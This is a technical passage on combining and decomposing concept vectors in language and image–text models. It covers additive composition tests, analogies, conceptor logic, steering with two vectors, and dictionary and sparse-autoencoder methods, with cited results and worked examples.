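If a model represents compounds as sums of their parts, a researcher could add the vectors for "red" and "car" instead of extracting one for "red car". A few hundred vectors could then represent tens of thousands of combinations. Whether this works depends on the compound, and psychologists had found a hard case long before anyone extracted concepts from models.

### The pet fish problem

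A typical pet is furry and warm, and a typical fish is greyish, but a typical pet fish is none of these. *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) uses this example to explain Jerry Fodor's argument that concepts can't be prototypes, which Fodor and Ernest Lepore later defended in *The red Herring and the pet fish* (1996). Fodor argued that concepts must combine systematically, because people can understand endlessly many new phrases, and that prototypes don't combine this way.

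Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised the problem in 1981 for fuzzy sets, in which a thing belongs to a concept to a degree between 0 and 1. The usual rule for "and" takes the lower of the two degrees. But *Concepts and Their Dynamics* (2012) recounts that people rate a guppy as an atypical pet and an atypical fish, yet a highly typical pet fish. Exemplars don't solve the problem either. *Contextualizing concepts using a mathematical generalization of the quantum formalism* (2013) points out that a guppy is unlikely to be among the first pets or fish that people think of.

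The rule may still rank things correctly. Suppose a goldfish scores 0.5 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish, a dog 0.9 and 0.1, and a shark 0.1 and 0.9. The rule takes the lower score for each, giving 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, so it ranks the goldfish as the best pet fish of the three, even though 0.5 is too low. This may be partly why a weighted and rescaled version of the rule explains a substantial share of the variation in people's ratings.

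Coecke and Lewis (2015), in *A Compositional Explanation of the 'Pet Fish' Phenomenon*, reply that "pet" acts as an adjective here, so it should change the vector for "fish" instead of being a second noun. In their simplest version, the two vectors are multiplied entry by entry. They invented weights for six properties, such as "scaly" and "lives in house", and built the adjective "pet" by adding the vectors for dog, cat and goldfish. The table gives cosine similarities, with a column for plain addition calculated from the same weights:

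| | Pet | Fish | Pet + fish | "Fish" multiplied by the adjective "pet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Dog | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Shark | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Even with addition, the goldfish is closer to the compound than to either part, so the pet fish effect alone doesn't rule out adding vectors. But addition barely separates the goldfish from the dog. Multiplication separates them much better because it removes any property that one of the parts lacks, such as fluffiness.

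However, the result depends on including the goldfish among the pets. If the adjective contains only the dog and the cat, the goldfish's similarity to "pet fish" falls to 0.60 and the dog's rises to 0.82. Fodor and Lepore could fairly object that the example already contained knowledge about pet fish.

### A test for composition

To test whether a compound is the sum of its parts, a researcher extracts vectors for "red", "car" and "red car" with the same template, layer and baseline words. They add the first two vectors and measure how close the sum is to the third. They also compare the sum with the vectors for wrong compounds that share one of the words, such as "blue car" and "red house".

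Suppose "red" is at (3, 0, 0) and "car" at (0, 4, 0), so their sum is (3, 4, 0):

| Extracted compound | Cosine with red + car | Cosine with car alone |
|---|---|---|
| Red car (2, 4, 1) | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Blue car (−2, 4, 1) | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Red house (2, 1, 4) | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The sum passes because it is much closer to "red car" than to either wrong compound. The wrong compounds have to include "blue car" because, as the last column shows, the vector for "car" alone would look like a good match for "red car" if the only alternative were "red house".

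Adding concept vectors can fail for a phrase like "fake gun". Suppose the entries stand for looking like a gun, being able to fire and being an imitation. With "gun" at (3, 4, 0) and "fake" at (0, 0, 3), the sum is (3, 4, 3). The extracted vector for "fake gun" might be (3, −2, 3), since a fake gun can't fire, and its cosine with the sum is only 0.37. The sum is closer to the vector for a counterfeit gun that copies a well-known brand but works, which might be (3, 4, 2), with a cosine of 0.99.

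No single vector for "fake" can fix this, because fake money loses its value and a fake flower loses its scent. "Stone lion" is even harder, because "stone" removes nearly everything about the lion except its shape. Coecke and Lewis give the milder example of red wine, which isn't a standard red. A matrix could keep a gun's appearance while reversing its ability to fire, which addition can't do, but fitting one takes many examples of "fake" with different nouns.

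A compound can also pass the test because of the words it contains. "Red car" contains the tokens "red" and "car", so its embedding may resemble their sum regardless of what the model has learned about red cars. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) compared embeddings of word pairs such as "duck, pond" with the sum of the words' separate embeddings. The similarity was 0.79 for BERT and close to 1 for word2vec, and the text encoders of joint image–text models nearly matched word2vec. According to the paper, this suggests that these encoders pick up keywords more than phrase structure.

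One check is to include pairs such as "milk chocolate" and "chocolate milk", which mean different things even though the representations of their parts have the same sum. Another is to extract the compound's representation from photographs, or from a description that uses neither word.

### Averages and analogies

The average of two vectors points in the same direction as their sum, so the choice between them matters only where length does, as in steering. If one vector is much longer than the other, it dominates both the sum and the average, so it is usually best to scale them to the same length first. (The next section covers the reverse problem of choosing concepts that add up to a given sample.)

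Subtracting one concept representation from another makes analogies possible. In the parallelogram model, which David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed in 1973, the answer to "A is to B as C is to what?" lies at B − A + C. In the best-known example, "woman" − "man" + "king" gives "queen".

The success of word-vector analogies such as "king" − "man" + "woman" ≈ "queen" depends partly on excluding the three input words from the possible answers. Suppose "man" is at (0, 1), "woman" at (0, −1), "king" at (4, 1) and "queen" at (3, −3). Then "king" − "man" + "woman" gives (4, −1), which has a cosine of 0.88 with "king" and 0.86 with "queen", so "queen" is the answer only if "king" is excluded.

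In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) compared people's answers to 846 analogies with those of six language models, including GPT-5-mini. They tested the parallelogram using GloVe's fixed word vectors. Its top guess matched only 4.8% of people's answers and 6.3% of the models', though it was choosing from 2.2 million words. Over the full range of answers, ranking words by their similarity to C, the third term in an analogy A:B::C:D, did better on average than the parallelogram.

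The parallelogram better explained which answers people liked. Another 390 people rated how well the answers preserved the relation, and answers from five of the six models scored slightly higher than the human answers, by up to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The models' lead was larger where their answers fitted the parallelogram better, but not where they were more similar to C. The lead disappeared when the researchers compared only the most common answers, because much of it came from people's weaker, less common answers.

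The models' hidden states showed little of this structure. How well an analogy fitted the parallelogram in GloVe predicted its rating with a standardised coefficient of 0.193, compared with 0.033–0.094 for the hidden states of four open models. The coefficients for hidden states were lower still when the word appeared in the analogy. These results combine many layers, so a particular layer might do better. A researcher who uses analogies on hidden states should still check that the result is better than simply taking the nearest neighbour of C.

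### AND, OR and NOT

Conceptors, the matrices that summarise a state cloud, can be combined with operations that resemble logic. Herbert Jaeger described them in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014):

$$\neg C = I - C, \qquad C_1 \wedge C_2 = (C_1^{-1} + C_2^{-1} - I)^{-1}, \qquad C_1 \vee C_2 = \neg(\neg C_1 \wedge \neg C_2)$$

NOT ($\neg$) keeps the directions that the conceptor suppresses. AND ($\wedge$) keeps the directions in which both sets of embeddings spread. OR ($\vee$) gives the conceptor for the two sets merged, with their correlation matrices added. All three operations can be computed without the original embeddings.

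Suppose two clouds spread along the same two directions, with extents of 4 and 1 for the first cloud and 4 and 0.25 for the second. With an aperture of 1, the conceptors and their combinations are:

| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| $C_2$ | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| $C_1$ AND $C_2$ | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| $C_1$ OR $C_2$ | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| NOT $C_2$ | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| $C_1$ AND NOT $C_2$ | 0.19 | 0.44 |

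The combination in the last row mostly keeps the second direction, along which the two concepts differ. It is the most useful one for separating a concept from a related concept.

The operations obey the laws of ordinary logic exactly only if every value is 0 or 1. For example, combining $C_1$ with itself using AND lowers a value of 0.80 to 0.67, so a long chain of ANDs pushes all values below 1 toward 0 unless the researcher increases the aperture to compensate. The formula for AND also fails if there are fewer embeddings than dimensions, because some values are then exactly 0 and the inverses don't exist. In that case, the code has to add a small number to the diagonal or use a more general definition.

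AND has the same limit as the fuzzy-set rule. If $\mathbf{x}\cdot C\mathbf{x}$ measures how well an embedding $\mathbf{x}$ fits a concept, the score for "pet AND fish" can never be higher than the score for "pet" or for "fish". A goldfish could still score higher for "pet AND fish" than any other animal does.

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, tested AND on GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model. They steered by multiplying the hidden state by the conceptor instead of adding a vector. On three tasks that each combined two simpler ones, such as giving a word's opposite in French, conceptors joined with AND did better than the average of two steering vectors. But conceptors also did better than steering vectors on single tasks, with 52% accuracy against 21% on opposites, so the advantage may not come from AND. On two of the three combined tasks,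 a single vector extracted from examples of the combined task did at least as well as the conceptors joined with AND.

Tasks like this may also be sequences of steps rather than conjunctions, since the model has to find the opposite and then translate it. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) looked for the intermediate answer in the hidden states of Llama 3 3B. The English opposite usually appeared before the model gave a word's opposite in Spanish, but the director's name usually didn't appear before it gave the birth year of a film's director. The model tended to skip the intermediate step when adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding gave a result close to the answer. In such cases, a vector for the first step may have little effect. Depending on the task, the model also failed on 20–100% of the combined questions for which it could do each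 step separately.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, tested AND and NOT on Gemma-2-2B with multiple-choice questions. One option reflected both concepts, two reflected one each, and one was neutral. They measured how much the concepts' main directions overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Concepts | Overlap | Probability of the option with both: no steering | With AND |
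|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning and sentiment | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Abortion and LGBTQ rights | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The paper concludes that AND needs concepts that overlap, but the gain was about the same for both pairs of concepts. The result for NOT is clearer. Steering with "abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights" raised the probability of the abortion-only option from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the LGBTQ-only option from 0.31 to 0.22. These figures are for the best settings of each method, and the comparison didn't include adding or subtracting ordinary vectors, which might have worked equally well.

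### Additive structure in image–text models

The most direct evidence for addition comes from joint image–text models. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, approximated CLIP's embedding of a caption with attribute $a$ and object $o$ as

$$\mathbf{u}_{a,o} \approx \mathbf{u}_0 + \mathbf{u}_a + \mathbf{u}_o, \qquad \mathbf{u}_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{o}\mathbf{u}_{a,o} - \mathbf{u}_0$$

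where $\mathbf{u}_0$ is the average of all the captions and $n$ is the number of objects. The vector for "red" is thus the average of "red car", "red house" and so on, minus the overall average, and the vector for an object works the same way. Trager and colleagues call these vectors ideal words, because they don't match the embedding of any actual word.

If the structure is exact, changing blue to red shifts every object's representation by the same vector. "Red car" then equals "blue car" + "red house" − "blue house", which is the analogy parallelogram again. Checking this equation is a strict version of the composition test, because it predicts the representation of "red car" without using it.

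Trager and colleagues also prove that exact addition requires the model's probabilities for the attribute and the object to be independent for any given image. "Green house" can break this condition because the phrase also suggests a greenhouse. When they gave an image generator the ideal words for "green" and "house" instead of the phrase, it produced houses that were green in colour.

They then used CLIP to label photographs with an attribute and an object:

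| Text vectors | Both labels right, MIT-States | Both labels right, UT Zappos (shoes) |
|---|---|---|
| One for every full caption | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| Attribute and object embedded separately | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| Ideal words | 11.5% | 10.8% |

On MIT-States, using 360 ideal words in place of 28,175 captions gave better results. Calculating the ideal words still requires embedding every caption once, so the smaller set reduces work only after that step. CLIP scored low on these labels with either set of vectors, which limits what the comparison can show.

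Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, measured additive structure in the image embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, using image sets that vary properties such as shape, size and colour in every combination. After they discarded directions unrelated to these properties, sums of one vector per property explained 40–60% of the remaining variance, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Much of the relevant variation therefore wasn't additive.

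Models with more additive embeddings were also better at recognising properties in new combinations. Uselis and colleagues trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, probes can generalise reliably to all combinations only if the embeddings are additive and the directions for different properties are at right angles. In the real models, these directions had an average cosine of about 0.1, which is fairly close to a right angle. The correlation is useful because a researcher can measure additivity before relying on sums.

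CLIP's embeddings all have the same length, so they lie on a sphere, but the sum of two embeddings generally doesn't. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) describes a method that follows the sphere's curve when combining concepts. To recognise blue squares, the method finds a direction for "blue" from images of other blue things and a direction for "square" from images of other squares, then uses both.

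### Which object is red?

Addition fails when a scene has two objects with different attributes:

$$\text{red} + \text{cube} + \text{blue} + \text{sphere} = \text{blue} + \text{cube} + \text{red} + \text{sphere}$$

A sum of word vectors records which words occur but not which colour belongs to which object. CLIP makes similar mistakes when it matches images with captions. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained linear probes on the image and text embeddings separately and found that each contains the right pairings. The mistakes arise when the two kinds of embedding are compared, and applying a linear map to the text embeddings reduced them. A caption can therefore fail to match an image even when both embeddings contain the right pairing.

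Savietto and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by extracting one vector for each whole combination, such as "red square". But adding such vectors together can also cause problems. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) embedded a phrase for each object in a scene, such as "large red rubber sphere". Used separately, the embeddings were almost perfect at finding images with the right attributes. When the researchers averaged a scene's embeddings into one search vector, recall among the top ten results was 0.094, compared with 0.230 for ordinary CLIP. The study therefore keeps one vector per object and compares the objects separately.

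### ConEm

A researcher can also combine concept vectors by placing them side by side in a prompt instead of adding them. In *CONEM*, Peck and Chen train new input embeddings for concepts such as "review", "film", "Rotten Tomatoes" and "positive", and leave the language model unchanged. Training adjusts the embeddings so that a text becomes more likely when it follows the ones for its concepts. A positive film review, for example, follows all four.

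To classify a text, the method tries the prompt with each possible sentiment and picks the one that makes the text most probable. Peck and Chen tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and compared it with prompts in ordinary English. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the classes:

| Dataset | Embeddings trained on that dataset | Embeddings trained on six datasets | English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
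| Yelp reviews | 0.862 | 0.338 | 0.625 |
| General tweets | 0.672 | 0.454 | 0.727 |
| Economic news | 0.657 | 0.437 | 0.429 |
| Finance tweets | 0.540 | 0.192 | 0.085 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.281 | 0.069 | 0.067 |
| Film reviews | 0.254 | 0.333 | 0.415 |
| Bitcoin tweets (not used in training) | – | 0.262 | 0.342 |

Embeddings trained on a single dataset beat the English prompt on four of six datasets. On finance tweets and economic news, however, the English prompt gave only the sentiment, without the context that the embeddings supplied.

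The embeddings trained on all six datasets are the best test of whether concepts can be reused, and they did badly. Giving every text the same label would score 0.333 with two equally common classes and 0.067 with five. The scores for film, Yelp and Amazon reviews are almost identical to these baselines, so the embeddings may hardly have distinguished the sentiments.

Peck and Chen also tested joined concepts on the Amazon dataset. Its five classes include "somewhat positive", which they represented by placing "positive" and "neutral" next to each other. The score of 0.281 was 8.1 points above chance, and they conclude that joining concepts did little harm. But the training data included reviews with this same pair of embeddings, so the combination wasn't new to the model. Outscoring the English prompt also shows little, because that prompt scored only 0.067.

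The Bitcoin tweets were a new dataset, but they used the same combination of context embeddings as the finance tweets. *ConEm*, a poster by Peck, Chen and Pacheco, describes a harder case, a set of finance news partly from mainstream newspapers. "Finance" and "mainstream news" had never occurred together in training, and this was one of two datasets with poor results. The researchers plan to rewrite their training code and try larger models, so the method may do better than it did on GPT-2.

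### Steering with two vectors

Adding two steering vectors works best when they are at right angles, because otherwise each strengthens or weakens the other's effect. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.46 between vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone, and −0.45 between vectors for a concise and an expert tone.

If both vectors have length 1 and a cosine of $c$, adding their sum moves the hidden state by $1 + c$ along each. This shift is 1.46 for casual and empathetic, which may be too strong, and only 0.55 for concise and expert. Different lengths make this worse. If the expert vector is three times as long as the concise one, the shift towards conciseness is 1 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.35, so the sum makes the reply less concise.

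Dividing the sum of the two vectors by $1 + c$ restores the full push along each. For concise and expert, this increases the length of the added vector from 1.05 to 1.91. But longer vectors are more likely to push the hidden state outside the range the model normally produces, which Braun suggests is one reason that strong steering degrades the output. The right strength may also vary between prompts. *SYNC* (2026) describes averaging as a remedy for overly large sums, but averaging weakens the push by halving each vector's own contribution.

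*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested several ways of applying two vectors at once in two models. Every method weakened the traits by at least 15%, one trait often dominated, and many replies were somewhat incoherent. Scaling the vectors to length 1 made the replies more coherent but tended to worsen the imbalance. The best compromise was to add both scaled vectors at layer 20, though the traits were still uneven.

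The evidence conflicts on whether to use one layer or two. The same study suggests that spreading the vectors over different layers can amplify both traits until the text becomes incoherent. *SYNC* cites work in which separate layers gave better results because the vectors interfered less. Trying both makes sense, as does scoring each trait separately, since an average can hide the loss of one.

Conceptors may produce degenerate text less often than addition does. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues counted a setting as degenerate if it made replies more than twice as long as usual, which mostly meant repetitive text. Adding the average activation for a concept produced degenerate text in 58% of settings, or 30% when they first subtracted an average for random sentences. Conceptors did so in 13% of settings when blended with the original hidden state, but in 38% when they replaced it. These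 tests used one concept at a time, so they don't show that conceptors solve the problem of combining two.

### When to extract the compound instead

Most of the evidence for addition comes from image–text models and concerns visible attributes of single objects, such as colour, shape and material. The evidence from language models covers a few pairs of tones, opinions and word tasks. None of these experiments separately tests compounds like "fake gun" or "stone lion", where one word cancels part of the other's meaning. Simple addition also can't represent relations such as "dog bites man", because swapping the dog and the man leaves the sum unchanged. Shani notes that representations with explicit rules for combining concepts remain largely unexplored in today's language models.

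A template can extract "red car" directly with one more model run, so there is little reason to rely on a sum for a handful of compounds. Combining vectors is more useful when there are too many compounds to extract or when retrieval finds no occurrences of a compound. In either case, a researcher can extract a sample of the compounds and use the composition test to see for which kinds of modifier the sum is inaccurate.

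## Breaking a representation down into concepts

Adding concept vectors estimates the embedding of a compound. The reverse task starts from an embedding, such as that of a photograph, and looks for a few concepts whose vectors add up to it. The concepts can come from a list the researcher writes in advance or from directions an algorithm finds in the data. Concepts on a list already have names, but the list may leave out some that the model has learned. An algorithm can find these missing concepts, though someone then has to work out what each direction represents.

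### Fitting an image with named concepts

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, built a dictionary from the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions. They pruned it so that no two entries had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and embedded each entry with CLIP's text encoder. One could also average each entry's embedding over several caption templates. To reduce the gap between text and image embeddings, they subtracted a separate average from each type of embedding and rescaled the results.

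Ideally, the method would find the smallest set of concepts whose sum comes close enough to the image. Trying every set is impractical, so SpLiCE minimises

$$\lVert C\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{z}\rVert^2 + 2\lambda\sum_j w_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the image's embedding, the columns of $C$ are the dictionary entries, and $w_j$ is the weight of concept $j$. The penalty sets most weights to zero, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list. The weights can't be negative because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. When the researchers allowed negative weights, the fit improved slightly, but the lists included more concepts that weren't in the picture.

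Suppose a photograph of buttered toast is at (0.6, 0.8), and the dictionary has "bread" at (1, 0), "butter" at (0, 1) and "toast" at (0.8, 0.6). With $\lambda = 0.1$, these are the best weights for three sets of concepts:

| Concepts | Weights | Sum | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.86 | (0.69, 0.52) | 0.088 | 0.172 | 0.260 |
| Bread and butter | 0.50, 0.70 | (0.50, 0.70) | 0.020 | 0.240 | 0.260 |
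| Toast and butter | 0.69, 0.29 | (0.55, 0.70) | 0.013 | 0.195 | 0.208 |

The method would select toast and butter. Without the penalty, 0.75 toast + 0.35 butter and 0.6 bread + 0.8 butter would fit equally well, since both give (0.6, 0.8), as does any weighted average of the two. The penalty favors the combination with toast because toast's vector lies between the other two, so smaller weights are enough. This result depends on the vectors in the dictionary and doesn't show that the model encoded toast rather than bread.

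With thousands of correlated entries, such substitutions are common. In *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) applied the method to CLIP's text embeddings before and after training had replaced the words "A photo of a" with vectors tuned for a classification task. On average, only 1.6 of a class's top ten concepts stayed in the top ten. For satellite images of cropland, "farmland" and "crops" fell out of the top 100, while "defend" and "baseman" entered the top ten. The researchers warn that some of this change may come from correlated entries replacing one another. One can check for this by repeating the fit with random halves of the dictionary and seeing whether a missing concept is replaced by a near-synonym or by something unrelated.

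A short list also leaves out much of the embedding. Kamiya and colleagues needed about 450 concepts to reach a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the trained prompts. Bhalla and colleagues used 5–20 concepts per image, which preserved much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. However, the cosine similarity with the original embedding was often no better than with a dictionary of random vectors. They suggest the missing part is mostly irrelevant detail, such as lighting and camera position. Yet some of their lists include "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw", so CLIP's text vectors can represent at least some of that detail.

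The missing part may also arise because the embedding of a combination is not exactly a weighted sum of the embeddings of its parts. When the researchers placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image, the best weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings had an average cosine of only about 0.76 with the embedding of the combined image. A cosine of 0.76 means the sum accounts for 58% of the embedding's squared length.

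Editing the weights gives better evidence that they are useful. Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero for photographs of faces. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The classifier used the reconstructed embeddings, so the test doesn't show that CLIP itself relies on these concepts.

The lists can also reveal problems in a dataset. In CIFAR-100, a standard image collection, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the top ten concepts for the class "woman". This prompted the researchers to look through the photographs, and they found that at least 70 of 600 showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

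### Finding concepts that combine

If the dictionary lacks the right words, an algorithm can search a set of embeddings for concepts. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) looks for concepts that combine correctly, so that adding the vectors for "white birds" and "small birds" gives a vector for small white birds.

They first examined concepts they already knew, averaging the embeddings of all red objects, all cubes and so on. They grouped the concepts into attributes, which are sets of alternatives such as colours or shapes, and found two properties:

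- Concepts from different attributes, such as red and cube, are roughly at right angles.
- Concepts from the same attribute, such as red and blue, are not.

Subtracting the baseline (the overall average) helps explain why the vectors for alternatives, such as different colours, aren't at right angles. If there are three equally common colours, their vectors add up to zero after the subtraction. If the vectors are also equally long, each pair has a cosine of −0.5.

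Existing methods satisfy at most one of the two properties. PCA puts all its directions at right angles, so it can't return directions for three colours that aren't at right angles to each other. K-means, dictionary learning and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allow any angle, so a vector for "red" can contain some "cube". Such a vector may still detect red objects well. NMF builds embeddings from parts with non-negative weights. On pictures of simple shapes, its vectors had an average AUROC of 0.907 for single concepts but combined poorly.

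Stein and colleagues' method, Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), finds one attribute at a time:

1. Choose a few random directions at right angles to one another, and describe each embedding only by its position along them.
2. Group the embeddings into a fixed number of clusters.
3. Adjust the directions so that the clusters become tighter and further apart, while keeping their centres close to the corresponding averages in the full space.
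4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result settles, then save the cluster centres as the concepts of one attribute.
5. Remove those directions from every embedding and start again.

Removing the directions guarantees that different attributes are at right angles to each other, while clustering doesn't constrain the angles between concepts within an attribute. The researcher has to choose the number of attributes, the number of concepts in each, and the number of directions.

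The researchers used five datasets: generated pictures of shapes (CLEVR), photographs of birds (CUB), images of skin lesions (HAM10000), true and false statements (Truth), and newsgroup posts (News). CLIP provided the image embeddings and Llama 2 13B the text embeddings. For parts of three datasets with known concepts, they measured how far each embedding was from the best weighted sum of the concepts it should contain:

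| Method | Cosine with the known concepts, shapes | Error, shapes | Error, birds | Error, statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | – | 3.162 | 0.462 | 3.743 |
| CCE | 0.992 | 3.163 | 0.459 | 3.689 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.745 | 3.367 | 0.498 | 3.708 |
| K-means | 0.728 | 3.474 | 0.496 | 3.727 |
| NMF | 0.732 | 3.716 | 0.495 | 3.781 |
| PCA | 0.580 | 3.684 | 0.472 | 3.975 |
| Random directions | 0.059 | 4.925 | 0.545 | 4.348 |

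CCE recovered the shapes and colours almost perfectly, but its lead was much smaller on the other two datasets. On the statements, three methods had lower errors than the known concepts, so a low error doesn't prove that a method has found the right concepts. In another test, a linear model predicted combinations of concepts from the scores for single concepts. CCE scored 0.648 on birds, slightly below PCA's 0.663 and well below the 0.808 for the known concepts.

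On the full datasets, CCE found concepts that no one had labelled, such as birds held in someone's hand. Adding this concept to "white birds" returned white birds in hands. The researchers had to name each concept by looking at examples, and they note that the method can't handle phrases like "hot dog", whose meanings aren't combinations of their parts. The later proof by Uselis and colleagues gives some support to CCE's assumption of right angles.

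### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a much larger dictionary from a model's activations. Its encoder turns a hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ into a list of feature strengths $\mathbf{s}$, most of which are zero, and its decoder adds up one direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ for each active feature:

$$\mathbf{s} = \operatorname{ReLU}(W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_j s_j\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}'$$

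ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard version, training minimises $\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j s_j$. This is the same trade-off as in SpLiCE, but the directions are learned along with the strengths and have no names. There are usually far more features than dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 dimensions.

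An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred much more often than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

The researchers also trained autoencoders on real activations while holding some parts at or near random values. These scored almost as well as fully trained ones on how well descriptions matched the features (0.87 against 0.90), and slightly better on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). In one version, each direction could move away from its random starting point until the cosine between them fell to 0.8, so training could determine up to 36% of its squared length. Even so, a new autoencoder's scores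 mean little unless they are compared with scores from these baselines.

### Concept Component Analysis

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that sparse autoencoders have no defined link to human concepts. Without such a link, it is unclear what a feature's strength measures, why the encoder needs ReLU, or what would count as a correct feature.

Their alternative starts with a definition. A concept is a hidden variable with a few possible values, such as past or present for tense, and these variables determine both the text so far and the next token. They prove that, under certain conditions, the state from which a language model predicts the next token is approximately

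$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \approx A\,\boldsymbol{\ell}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\ell}(\mathbf{x})$ lists the logarithm of the probability of every value of every concept, given the text $\mathbf{x}$. The matrix $A$ mixes these numbers together, and the method, ConCA, tries to undo the mixing.

The proof assumes that the output vectors are varied enough, that the text leaves almost no doubt about any concept, and that different next tokens imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts. The second assumption is demanding. "She walked past the plant" doesn't make clear which kind of plant is meant, and researchers often want to study such cases.

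The definition changes where sparsity belongs. If a text is positive with probability 0.9 and negative with probability 0.1, the natural logarithms are −0.11 and −2.30. In a sparse autoencoder, a value near zero means that a feature is inactive, but here it means that the concept is almost certainly present. ConCA therefore applies the penalty after converting the logarithms back to something like probabilities:

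$$\lVert\hat{\mathbf{f}}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\rVert^2 + \alpha\,S(g(\hat{\boldsymbol{\ell}}))$$

Here $\hat{\boldsymbol{\ell}}$ is the encoder's estimate of the logarithms, $\hat{\mathbf{f}}$ is the reconstruction, and $S$ is the sparsity penalty. The exponential function made training unstable, so $g$ is a smoother substitute for it. The encoder has no ReLU and includes a normalisation step to reduce overfitting.

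Many different unmixings fit the activations equally well, as with toast and bread, so sparsity is again needed to select one. Training also doesn't force the outputs to be log-probabilities. They can be positive, while log-probabilities can't, and the implied probabilities of past and present needn't add up to 1.

To test the method, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each of 27 contrasts that change a single concept, then correlated its output with the extracted features. The correlations were about 0.70–0.80 for the best version of ConCA and 0.60–0.70 for sparse autoencoders, in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The classifiers are based on the same theory as ConCA, so this isn't an independent test. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, ConCA often did better, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Its lead was more consistent on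 eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples. ConCA defines more clearly what a feature should be, but people still have to name the features it extracts.

### CFM: concepts for parts of an image

In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's embeddings of image patches, so it shows where in a picture each concept occurs. It has 8,192 features, of which 12 are active per patch on average. During training, the first features in the list have to reconstruct the patch's embedding without the rest, which encourages them to represent broad concepts and leaves the details to later features.

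To find relations between features, the researchers calculated how often feature $i$ is active in patches where feature $j$ is active, giving more weight to patches where $j$ is strong:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{p:\,i,j\text{ active}} a_{jp}}{\sum_{p:\,j\text{ active}} a_{jp}}$$

where $a_{jp}$ is the strength of $j$ in patch $p$. If $C_{ij}$ is above a threshold, $i$ becomes a parent of $j$. "Turtle" can thus become a parent of "leatherback turtle", but also of "turtle shell", so the hierarchy mixes kinds with parts.

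These relations also help with naming features. The usual way to name a CLIP direction, used in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026), is to pick the word with the most similar text embedding. This fails for a detailed feature that represents only what its parent leaves out. Suppose the feature for "ship" is (4, 0) and a child feature is (0, 3), while the word "sailboat" is at (4, 3) and "curtain" is at (0.5, 3). The child alone has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with "curtain" and 0.60 with "sailboat", so it would be named "curtain". CFM adds the parent to the child before picking a word, which gives (4, 3) and the name "sailboat".

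In a study of about 1,000 concepts, people rated more than half as mostly or completely consistent. GPT-5.5 agreed with the direction of 80% of the parent–child links among consistent and related concepts (chance is 50%). The evidence for the concepts' names is weaker. They were closer to people's own descriptions than random names were, but that is a low standard, and the researchers acknowledge that naming still needs work.

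### Naming what an algorithm finds

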